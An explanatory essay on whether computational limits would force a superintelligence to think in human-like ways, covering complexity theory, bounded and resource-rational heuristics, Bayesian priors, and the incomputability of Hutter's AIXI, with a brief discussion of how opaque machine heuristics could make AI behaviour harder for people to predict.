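# Computational limits and superintelligence: whether an advanced agent would have to think within human-like bounds

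## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Computational limits on intelligence are the bounds that logic, physics and hardware place on what a reasoning system can work out in the time it has. They would apply even to a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The best-known formal ideal of intelligence is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computation. No computer can run AIXI, so any physical agent will fall short of it and have to use methods that need less computation.

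People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some argue that humans also fall short of the ideal. Humans use rules of thumb because exact reasoning takes too much computation, so a machine under the same constraint might end up thinking in much the same way, and not much better. Others argue that there is a lot of room between human ability and the ideal, and no particular reason to expect a machine to stop near the human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, places superintelligence in that range, with AIXI as an endpoint that increasingly powerful systems could approach but never reach.

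### Three questions and a delivery van

The disagreement conflates three questions: whether any physical agent must approximate, whether its approximations would resemble human ones, and whether approximating would keep it near human ability. A yes to the first doesn't imply a yes to the other two, as planning a delivery route shows.

Suppose a van has to leave a depot, visit 20 addresses and return by the shortest route. If direction makes no difference, there are about 1.2 billion billion possible loops, and a computer that measured a billion of them every second would need more than 38 years. Better exact methods solve the problem quickly for 20 addresses, but the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows faster than any fixed power of the number of stops. With enough addresses and limited time, everyone has to accept a route that may not be the shortest.

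A human dispatcher might group the addresses by neighbourhood, join the groups into a loop and stop when the loop looks sensible. A program might start from an arbitrary loop and swap pairs of legs whenever a swap shortens the trip, repeating this millions of times. Both methods approximate the shortest route, but they have little else in common. A programmer could also copy the dispatcher's method exactly and run it for ten thousand vans within hours. The program would then approximate the way a human does but plan far more routes than a human could in that time.

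An answer can be the best possible before anyone can prove that it is. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (December 2026) gives an example. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map, but he could not show that it was the shortest. By June, researchers had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was at most 69 units, or less than a hundredth of one percent, longer than the shortest. In May 2004, after computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine, they raised the lower bound to Helsgaun's figure, which proved that his trip was the shortest.

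No dispatcher working by hand comes near that. Route planning is one narrow task, and the Swedish tour is no evidence that a general superintelligence is possible. But it does show that having to approximate doesn't imply staying near human level.

### Limits of every machine, of some hardware, of one species

People also use "limit" for three different things. Some limits hold for every machine. Genewein and colleagues list theorems of logic, the resources that certain computations need in the worst case, and physical bounds such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. They add that the world runs in real time, so even a superintelligence has to wait for the result of an experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough.

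Other limits depend on the hardware. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. A skull has a fixed volume, but engineers can add more memory to a computer. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy a digital system together with everything it has learned, which nobody can do with a brain.

Some habits of thought are particular to one species, such as the human habit of sorting addresses by neighbourhood. Whether a machine would share a habit depends on where the habit comes from. If people sort by neighbourhood because they can hold only a few items in mind at once, a machine with a large working memory doesn't need to. But the shortcut would also help the machine if people use it because towns are in fact clustered. Much of the argument about whether artificial minds would resemble human ones is over which explanation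 fits which habit.

### Problems that no program solves, and problems that take too long

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can follow without judgement. A problem is computable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every input, and incomputable if no algorithm does.

The standard example of an incomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm does this in every case. If some algorithm H did, a programmer could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D would then do the opposite, running forever if H's output is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". If D were given its own text, H's output about D would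 therefore be wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

This proof doesn't depend on speed or memory, so better hardware doesn't help. Turing ruled out only a single method that works for every program. Programmers can still tell that many particular programs will stop.

Most practical problems are computable, but solving them can take too much time or memory. A problem is tractable if the time and memory it requires grow slowly enough with its size for solving it to remain feasible. In theory this usually means polynomial growth, where these requirements rise no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square. Under exponential growth, each added item multiplies them, for instance by two.

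| Items (n) | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | about 1.1 billion | about a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 million billion | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little in the right-hand columns. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle about ten more items in the same time, and a machine a million times as fast about twenty more. A better algorithm can help far more, because it may make the running time grow more slowly as items are added.

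Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems by this kind of growth. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, even on the hardest inputs. NP is the class in which every yes has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip through these towns of at most 500 kilometres?" belongs to NP, since anyone who has such a trip can add up its legs, though failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. This problem is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be adapted to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

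Every problem in P is in NP, but whether the two classes are the same has been an open question since 1971. Most researchers believe that they differ, according to Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. AI laboratories announced several related results in late 2026. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long the worst cases of some problems must take to solve. Independent researchers were organising a review of the claim when The Standard published *Shock, vindication, regret*. Another result concerns an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and it leaves the original question unresolved, according to Anthropic's paper as quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

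All of this concerns the worst case, which is the resources an algorithm needs on the hardest input of a given size. Typical inputs may need far less. The Swedish tour is an enormous instance of an NP-complete problem, and researchers solved it exactly with a great deal of computation, but their solution didn't settle how hard the problem is in general.

When an exact answer would take too much computation or data, people and programs use heuristics and approximations instead. A heuristic is a procedure that saves computation or data by giving up a guarantee of the best answer, such as driving to the nearest address you have not yet visited. An approximation is a computation that is meant to approach an ideal answer but stops short of it, with or without a known bound on the error. The Swedish route was an approximation without a known bound in March 2003 and had a known bound of 69 units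 in June.

### Choosing well on a budget

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, brought such limits into the theory of choice. In 1955 he objected to the economists' picture of a person who surveys every option and picks the best. Real people choose with limited information, time and computing power, and Simon called choice within those limits bounded rationality. His chooser sets an aspiration level, a result that would be good enough, and takes the first option that reaches it. He later called this strategy satisficing. For example, a dispatcher who wants the van back by five satisfices by picking the first route she finds that gets it back in time.

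Simon's account describes real choosers fairly well, but it is less helpful for judging how good a limited agent could be. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian offered a standard for that in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They start from perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). Working out that action takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. A program that eventually finds the perfect choice is not much use either. In chess, they note, it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose on time.

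They therefore distinguish what is computable from what is feasible. An agent's behaviour is computable if some program eventually produces the right outputs. It is feasible on a given machine if some program on that machine produces them when the agent needs them, which is a much stricter requirement.

One might try to have the agent pick the best way of deliberating before each decision. Russell and Subramanian object that this choice takes time too, and is often harder than the decision itself. Their solution is to compare whole programs, because programs are what a designer controls:

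$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that $M$ can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the range of environments the agent may meet, each with a probability. $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average value of what happens when $M$ runs program $l$ in those environments, including the effects of any delays. The argmax is the program with the highest average value. An agent that runs this program on $M$ is bounded-optimal, meaning that no other program $M$ can run would do better on average.

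The best program depends on the machine that runs it. Russell and Subramanian describe three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. They prove that under a fixed deadline the best program is the most valuable rule that finishes in time. With a six-second deadline, that is the five-second rule. On a machine twice as fast, the seven-second rule finishes in 3.5 seconds and becomes the best program. Similarly, even if human thinking were the best possible use of a brain, it might not be the best use of other hardware, such as a data centre.

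The definition of bounded optimality does not include a method for finding the best program. Eight megabytes of memory hold about 67 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, and Russell and Subramanian had not identified the best chess player among them. A real superintelligence would presumably fall short of both bounded optimality and AIXI.

### Who expects what

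The case for a ceiling usually rests on combinatorial explosion, the growth shown in the table above. A commenter on the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* suggests that intelligence eventually comes down to trying possibilities, and that good planning and neural networks can reduce the number of possibilities without ending the explosion. The commenter calls this a "possible soft limit", which could be slightly above the best human's ability or far above it. A ceiling near human ability is a stronger claim, and anyone making it would have to explain why the explosion starts to limit intelligence at roughly the level human brains happen to have reached.

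The post itself takes the opposite side, arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on how capable AI can become, because the theory's main results concern methods that work on every instance of a problem. An agent facing a single instance can exploit a regularity in it, accept an approximate answer or find a way around the problem. The author expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would hold it back much.

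Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, assumes that an advanced agent need not share human limits. He imagines a superintelligence with far more computing resources than people have. To understand what people want, it must model their constraints, much as a parent has to work out what a toddler wants. For example, it would have to recognize that people may want a cure for cancer even though they have failed to find one.

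Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. They base this only partly on raw computing power. They write that brute-force search fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems, and that the gains have come from better heuristics and other ways of searching less. They think diminishing returns or a hard limit on the growth of computing power might stop progress, but they do not claim to know at what level. They also list fundamental limits, but these do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

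## The human mind: limits of time, computation and communication

Human thinking relies heavily on shortcuts, and researchers have traced many of them to limits that people work under.

### What brains lack and computers can have

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that three limits explain much of what is distinctive about human intelligence. People have little time to learn, a single brain to think with, and no way to copy what they know directly into someone else's head.

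People have limited time, which limits the data they can learn from. A human life lasts less than a million hours, and some things must be learned much sooner. People could not survive, for example, if they needed to see thousands of tigers before they could recognise one. Learning from so little data requires strong inductive biases, the machine learning term for factors other than data that influence a learner's conclusions. Engineers can usually give a machine more data instead. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person would have to talk without a break for over 5,000 years to say that much.

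Griffiths uses the second limit, computation, to explain why people break problems into parts. A Rubik's cube, for example, can be solved from any position in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure for a person to learn. The fastest human solvers instead memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves and aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. This takes them around 50 moves, but the method can be written down in a short booklet.

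Griffiths concludes that subgoals are a consequence of limited computation, and that an agent able to plan a whole task would not need them. This is true in principle, but planning most real tasks to the end takes more computation than any computer has. An ordinary working week has far too many possible plans to search, so a real machine would probably need subgoals too. Its subgoals might be further apart than human ones, or in places where no person would put them.

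People cannot copy knowledge from brain to brain, so they depend on language, teaching and writing, and on institutions such as scientific journals. Griffiths remarks that being destroyed may not be so bad for a digital system that has already passed on what it knows. He expects that machines without this limit might not need teaching or language among themselves. Current language models still use language because people trained them on it and want to talk to them.

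Some machines face human-like limits. Cosmologists have little data however much computing power they buy, and a self-driving car has to decide before it reaches the junction. Griffiths's best example is a space probe, which has limited power and slow, narrow contact with Earth, so it has to operate on its own. He expects such a probe to think more like a person. Most machines don't have to be self-contained, fast and general at once, so he expects most of them to have what he calls a different flavour of intelligence. His claim is about how closely machine intelligence would resemble ours, and leaves open whether it would be better or worse.

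### Putting a price on thought

To say that a shortcut suits a limited brain, one needs a way of comparing shortcuts. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, supply one by subtracting the cost of thinking from the value of what the thinking achieves. They call a heuristic resource-rational if it makes this difference as large as possible:

$$h^{\star} = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \left( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid h, s, B, E] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid h, s, B, E] \right)$$

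$B$ is a brain and $H_B$ is the set of heuristics it can carry out. $E$ is the environment, and $s$ is the situation as the person sees it. The first term is the person's expected utility from the result. The second is the average value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental effort. The formula applies Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to brains, one decision at a time.

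Suppose someone has to choose among seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so she takes it without looking at the other five. One of them might have paid more, but if looking takes effort and the likely improvement is small, stopping there gives her the most benefit after accounting for the effort.

Nobody solves the equation before choosing a gamble, since that would take more thought than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already done most of the search for good rules, so people usually have a reasonable one ready, though not a perfect one. In planning studies they review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, and chose the same mental step as the optimal strategy about 55% of the time.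 In some simple visual tasks, people gathered more information than was worth the time.

Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present the approach mainly as a method for finding good hypotheses. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that they sometimes go from using the method to claiming that people are resource-rational. The distinction matters for comparisons with machines because, if human heuristics are only roughly adapted to human brains, better heuristics would improve on human thinking even without better hardware.

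Better hardware would also change which heuristics are best, as a faster machine did for Russell and Subramanian's three decision rules.

### Estimates that stop too soon

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the number was irrelevant to the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a number they already have in mind, the anchor, and adjust it too little.

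Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether adjusting too little from an initial estimate, or anchor, could be a sensible use of time. On their account, a person improves the estimate in small steps. After enough steps the anchor would no longer matter, but every step takes time, so it can be reasonable to stop while the estimate is still too close to the anchor. If that is why people stop, they should adjust more when mistakes matter more and less when time is more valuable.

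The researchers recruited 30 people online and excluded six who misunderstood the task. The others predicted when a commuter would get on a bus, given the timetable, the time he reached the stop and ten earlier departures. Everyone made 20 predictions in each of four conditions. Out of a possible 100 points, they lost either 0 or 30 for each second of thought and either 0 or 10 for each unit of error, depending on the condition.

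On average, people seemed to start from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and move 41% of the way to the true value. They moved 57.8% of the way when they lost points only for errors, and 19.6% when they lost points only for time. If the bus was 27.5 minutes late, they would guess about 19 minutes in the first case and about 11 in the second. The figure was 42.5% when they lost points for both and 43.6% when they lost points for neither.

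The differences between conditions are better evidence than the shortfall. Nobody can foresee a particular day's delay from a timetable, so even a perfect reasoner's predictions would vary less than the real departures. The researchers also had to infer the anchors from people's answers. In a second experiment they supplied the anchors, and people again adjusted less when taking time was heavily penalized and more when errors were.

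If a computer followed the same procedure and each step took a millionth of a second, it would usually have time to continue until the anchor had no noticeable effect.

### How many possibilities to consider

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) start from a study in which people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer closely matched the best prediction from real baking times, but individual answers varied about as widely as the plausible baking times themselves. Each person seems to think of one or a few possible cakes and answer accordingly. Vul and colleagues call each imagined possibility a sample and ask how many samples a person should take before deciding.

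A simplified version of their problem has two options, and each sample independently points to the right one with probability 0.7. The person goes with the majority. One sample gives a 0.7 chance of being right, three give 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and five give 0.837. Suppose a right choice earns a point, a wrong choice loses one, and acting takes ten seconds. The best number of samples to take before acting then depends on how long each one takes.

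| Samples | Chance of being right | Points per minute at 10 seconds a sample | Points per minute at 0.01 seconds a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.85 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.67 | 4.02 |
| 37 | 0.995 | 0.16 | 5.72 |
| 101 | over 0.999 | 0.06 | 5.45 |

For the slow thinker one sample is best, because taking three doubles the time per decision and adds only eight percentage points of accuracy. For the fast thinker the best number is 37, which takes less than four tenths of a second in total and more than doubles the score. Taking many more isn't worthwhile even for the fast thinker. The best number also depends on the penalty for mistakes. With no penalty, the fast thinker should take 31 samples, and the slow thinker should take none and guess as quickly as possible.

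Thinking longer gains less in the model that Vul and colleagues use, because sampling can only identify the likelier option, which may still be wrong. If the likelier option is right 70% of the time, a single sample leads to the right choice 58% of the time, and unlimited sampling raises that only to 70%. Averaging over easy and hard choices, and assuming that mistakes lose as much as successes gain, they find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. They guess that many laboratory tasks are near that ratio.

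People may think more when a decision matters more. Across 25 studies, people appeared to use more samples when more money was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61. The studies differed in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

If people decide after one or two samples because each sample takes time, a machine that samples quickly has no reason to copy them. But a shortage of samples also affects which possibilities are worth imagining, and it is less clear whether a machine should copy people in that respect. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, gives the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Someone who imagined random pulls of the trigger would need 38 of them before the chance of never imagining the bullet fell below one in a thousand. Someone with time for only a few samples does better to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied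 by how much it matters, but as a result people overestimate the chance of rare disasters such as shark attacks.

A computer could simulate thousands of trigger pulls, so it would not need to exaggerate the chance of disaster as people do. But if a disaster had a one-in-a-billion chance, even a million random samples would probably miss it. A machine might therefore also concentrate on disasters, but it could track how much it had exaggerated them and correct its final estimate.

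### When the data run out first

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, defends human heuristics on different grounds. He argues that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex model even if thinking took no time or effort. One example is the take-the-best rule. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person using it goes through clues in order of reliability, such as whether each city is a capital or has a major football team, and decides by the first clue on which the cities differ, ignoring the rest. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that such rules can predict new cases better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight. Lieder and Griffiths accept the general point that more information and reasoning do not automatically improve decisions.

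Two kinds of error explain this. Bias is how far a method's answers are off on average, and variance is how much they change from one set of data to another. A complex model can fit almost any pattern, so it has little bias, but with little data it also fits chance patterns that won't recur. A simple rule may be slightly wrong everywhere and still have less total error, because it has little to learn. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) shows that several families of simple rules make substantial progress after only a few training examples.

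Suppose a dispatcher wants to know how long deliveries to a new customer take on average. Across all customers the average is 20 minutes, and individual customers' averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Single visits to the same customer vary more, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. After four visits she could take their average, which is unbiased but has an expected squared error of 10²/4 = 25. She could instead ignore the visits and assume 20 minutes, which has an expected squared error of 3² = 9. Assuming 20 minutes has the lower expected error until she has data from twelve visits. A supercomputer wouldn't help her, because the average is already easy to calculate and its error comes from having only four visits.

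So faster hardware doesn't refute Gigerenzer's argument where the data stay the same. A Bayesian would instead object that the dispatcher's choice is too narrow. In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a prior, which gives each possible answer a probability, and revises those probabilities when new data arrive. Griffiths uses priors to state a learner's inductive biases explicitly. The dispatcher's prior is what she knows about customers in general. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, her best estimate gives the four visits a weight of 26% and the 20-minute figure 74%. Its expected squared error is 6.6, lower than that of either of her original options. A Bayesian would say that a simple rule works when it resembles a good prior, and that someone with the good prior doesn't need the rule.

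The hard part is then finding the prior. The dispatcher learned hers from earlier customers. People may owe much of theirs to evolution, which Griffiths compares to training on a larger data set before life begins. Engineers can imitate this with metalearning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. A machine with the records of a million customers would have a better prior than any dispatcher, and that advantage comes from data as much as from speed. For an event unlike anything on record, neither would have much of a prior. A superintelligence might then also do best with a crude rule, possibly the same one a person would use.

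### Problems that stay hard when approximated

The dispatcher's Bayesian estimate takes a few multiplications, but the number of calculations grows quickly in richer models. Six variables can influence one another in over 3 million ways, as Vul and colleagues point out, and ten variables can do so in more than four billion billion. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman write in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* that exact Bayesian inference is intractable in all but the simplest models, so both minds and machines have to approximate it.

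The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij turned this kind of difficulty into a test for theories of the mind. According to her tractable cognition thesis, set out in 2008, human minds can solve only problems that a system with limited resources can solve in a reasonable time. A theory that implies people routinely solve an intractable problem is therefore wrong or incomplete.

Van Rooij allows computation time to grow exponentially, rather than polynomially, with some feature of the problem, provided that this feature stays small in the situations people meet. Suppose someone has to reason about 1,000 facts. A method that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is hopeless. But if only ten of the facts interact in complicated ways, a method that takes 2¹⁰ × 1,000 steps finishes after about a million.

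Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued in 2011 that accepting approximate answers is not enough to avoid intractability, because adequate approximations to Bayesian inference can be intractable too. Vul and colleagues reply that a few samples are often sufficient for a good decision. Their reply is only partly successful, because they assume that every sample comes from exactly the right probability distribution, and they admit that producing one may take a great deal of calculation. The ten seconds in the table above include all of that calculation.

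Computers face this hardness too, and they may end up sharing human shortcuts that exploit structure in the world, such as sorting addresses by neighbourhood. Lieder and Griffiths describe an analysis in which the best strategy is often to reason with only the one to three most relevant variables. If most of the others make no difference, a machine has the same reason to ignore them. But if they make a small difference that isn't worth a person's effort, a machine with plenty of computing power could consider thirty.

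Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, an intelligent system has finite capacity, has to respond in real time, and may at any moment receive a task that nobody prepared it for. An agent with unlimited computation would not count as intelligent, however well it performed.

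Under Wang's definition, every intelligent machine has to manage without guarantees of the best answer, but this does not determine how capable it can become. A system a million times as fast as a brain still could not work out everything relevant to an open-ended problem, so it would count as intelligent in Wang's sense, and it could be far more capable than any human.

### Shortcuts that nobody recognises

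*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) says that AI safety proposals have taken up resource rationality because machines will have to serve people with limited cognitive abilities and perhaps inconsistent preferences. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raises the opposite problem in *Biased AI heuistics*: how people would understand a machine's shortcuts. He imagines a highly capable AI with a huge number of heuristics, none of them human. Such an AI would be harder to predict than a human, whose biases people know a good deal about, or an ideal agent, which they can reason about.

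Armstrong's example is an AI that changes its mind too readily when it gets new information. Its operators would probably notice that. They might not notice if it did so only in some subjects or with some kinds of evidence, and it could have many other biases that nobody would think to look for. The AI could still perform at a high level, but he worries that people would be worse at predicting its decisions, and so at making sure it behaved well.

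A commenter objects that heuristics take less computation than ideal reasoning, so they might also make the AI easier for outsiders to predict. That would help if the outsiders knew the heuristics. But a reply in the same discussion says programmers may never have written them down, because the AI could have acquired them through machine learning. Even an AI that started with human heuristics might quickly replace them with modified ones.

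## AIXI: an agent with unlimited computation

AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, evaluates every available course of action, and takes the best one. Hutter published his first definition of it in 2000. Because the definition is exact, researchers can prove how far AIXI is from being computable and in what sense no agent could do better.

### Actions, percepts and programs

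An agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent performs an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess the reward might be 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 on all other moves. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

To choose well, the agent has to predict how the environment will respond, and at the start it knows nothing about it. AIXI's predictions rest on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. This is prediction by a weighted mixture of all programs that fit the data, in which each extra bit of program length halves the weight. The total weight behind a sequence $x$ is

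$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

$U$ is a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. $p$ is a program whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or one in 1,024, which is also the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. To predict the next symbol, one adds each possible symbol to the sequence and compares the total weights of the resulting sequences. Short programs count most at first, and a program no longer counts once its output disagrees with the data.

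Solomonoff's prior is for a learner with no earlier cases to draw on, unlike the dispatcher, who could use earlier customers to estimate delivery times for a new one. In theory, the learner still learns quickly. If some 1,000-bit program generates a sequence, the number of wrong predictions never exceeds a fixed multiple of 1,000, even if the sequence runs to billions of bits. Partly random data are harder to predict, because even someone who knew the true probabilities would make mistakes. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof that if such a person makes $E$ mistakes, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E$ plus a number that grows like the square root of $E$.

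AIXI extends this from predicting to acting. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The current cycle is $k$, and the last cycle of the agent's life is $m$. In cycle $k$, the agent takes action $a_k$ and receives observation $o_k$ and reward $r_k$. A program that might be the environment is written $q$, its length in bits is $\ell(q)$, and $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is the universal machine's output when it runs $q$ on the agent's actions.

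The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would output exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$ in response to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$. The percepts before cycle $k$ have already happened, so programs that would have output different ones contribute nothing, and this is how AIXI learns. The square bracket contains the reward still to come in one possible future.

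The alternating sums and maxima perform the planning, which computer scientists call expectimax. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each max takes the best action given everything seen up to that point. The arg max at the front picks the action that leads to the highest total.

### Three programs and two buttons

Suppose the agent faces a box with two buttons, A and B, and only three programs fit everything it has seen so far.

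| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total weight | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 2/7 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/7 | 0 | 1 |

With one press left, A is worth 4/7 + 2/7 = 6/7 on average. B is worth 2/7 × 2 + 1/7 × 1 = 5/7, so AIXI presses A.

With two presses left, AIXI presses B first instead of A. If the agent starts with B, the reward shows which program is running, so it can make the best second press. Under program 1 it gets 0 and then 1 from A. Under program 2 it gets 2 twice, and under program 3 it gets 1 twice. The average total is (4 × 1 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 2)/7 = 2. If the agent starts with A and gets 1, it can't tell program 1 from program 2, and its best second press is A again, for a total of 2. If it gets 0, program 3 must be running, and pressing B gives 1. The average total from starting with A is therefore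 (6 × 2 + 1 × 1)/7, or about 1.86.

The formula has no separate rule for curiosity. Pressing B first is worthwhile only because the agent can use what it learns. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. The full definition requires the same calculation over infinitely many programs and an entire lifetime.

### Why no computer can run it

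Learning and planning each make AIXI impossible to run, for different reasons. To learn as AIXI does, a computer would have to find every program that reproduces the agent's history. Some programs run forever without producing their next percept, and because of the halting problem, no algorithm can identify them all. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that reproduces the history. The total rises towards the right value, but nobody can tell how much weight is still missing.

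Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable for every choice of universal machine, with an argument much like Turing's. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then run this program alongside the agent, giving no reward while the agent's actions match the program's and the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle after the first mismatch. This environment is computable, so it has some weight in AIXI's mixture, say one in a million. AIXI's actions always match, so it receives no reward, and the value it expects from continuing to match eventually falls below one in a million. But the expected value of deviating is at least one in a million, so AIXI would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

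Planning takes too long even for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. With two actions and four percepts, each cycle has eight possible outcomes, so a plan for $m$ cycles has $8^m$ branches. At a billion branches a second, the search takes about one second for 10 cycles, 36 years for 20 and 39 billion years for 30. Four percepts is also very few, since even an image of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values.

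A planner can avoid this tree if nothing relevant is hidden. In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the complete state of the world, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. The planner needs one decision for each state instead of one for each possible history, and it can compute these decisions in polynomial time.

If part of the state is hidden, the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen. Leike and Hutter cite earlier proofs that deciding whether some plan does better than a given threshold is then PSPACE-complete for a limited number of cycles and undecidable (incomputable) for an unlimited number. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class.

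The finite result holds even when actions only gather information, as when a doctor orders tests that don't affect the disease. But these results concern the worst case, and people plan with hidden information every day.

### Getting closer without knowing how close

Some incomputable problems are further out of reach than others. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops, is limit computable, meaning that a computer can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. The computer first guesses "runs forever", then runs the program and changes the guess to "stops" if the program stops. The guess always ends up right, but while the program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether the current guess is final. For problems beyond this level, an ordinary computer can't make guesses that are sure to settle on the right answer. That would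 require at least a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers halting questions.

In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit computable, but Leike and Hutter later showed that this isn't true by default. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either action would do, but a program that keeps improving its estimates of both values may switch between the actions forever, because no finite amount of calculation can establish that the values are equal.

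The other obstacle affects agents with no fixed last cycle. In Hutter's original definition for such agents, reward counts only in futures that never end, and checking that a future never ends is harder than the halting problem. Oddly, the definition also makes AIXI choose an action that gives a tiny reward and lets the world continue without further reward over one that gives a reward of 1 and ends the world.

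Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by counting every reward as it arrives and accepting any policy whose value is always within a small amount ε of the best. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history.

| Agent | Status | What someone approximating it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Original AIXI with no fixed last cycle | Not limit computable, at least for some universal machines | No program whose actions are sure to settle on AIXI's |
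| AIXI within ε of the best, counting every reward | Limit computable for all universal machines | A program that gives a better answer eventually, with no sign of when |
| An agent within ε of the best that already knows its environment, which never ends | Computable | A definite answer after a finite but possibly enormous time |

The last row shows that the incomputability comes from learning. Once the agent knows its environment, what remains is the exploding search.

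The middle row gives a researcher an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment to take its current answer. Researchers can't bound its error as they did for Helsgaun's Swedish tour. If a program could compute an error bound that was sure to shrink towards zero, it could wait until the bound fell below ε and then act. That would make AIXI computable to within ε, which Leike and Hutter rule out for some universal machines.

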